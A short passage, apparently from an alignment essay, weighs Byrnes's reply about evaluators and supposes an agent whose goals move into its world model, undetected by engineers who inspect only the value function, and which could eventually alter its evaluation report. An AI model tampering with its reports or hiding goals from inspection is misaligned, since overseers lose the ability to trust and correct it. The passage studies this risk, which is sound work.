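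Byrnes's reply works as long as the agent keeps trying plans and getting rewards for them. A wrong belief about its job would eventually lead to plans that a good evaluator scores low. But if the evaluator is perfect, the agent would propose the same patches throughout training whether its belief was right or wrong, so it would earn the same rewards until it found a way to alter the report. Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment showing an agent's goals moving into its world model, and it may not happen. If it does, engineers who inspect only the value function would find nothing wrong.
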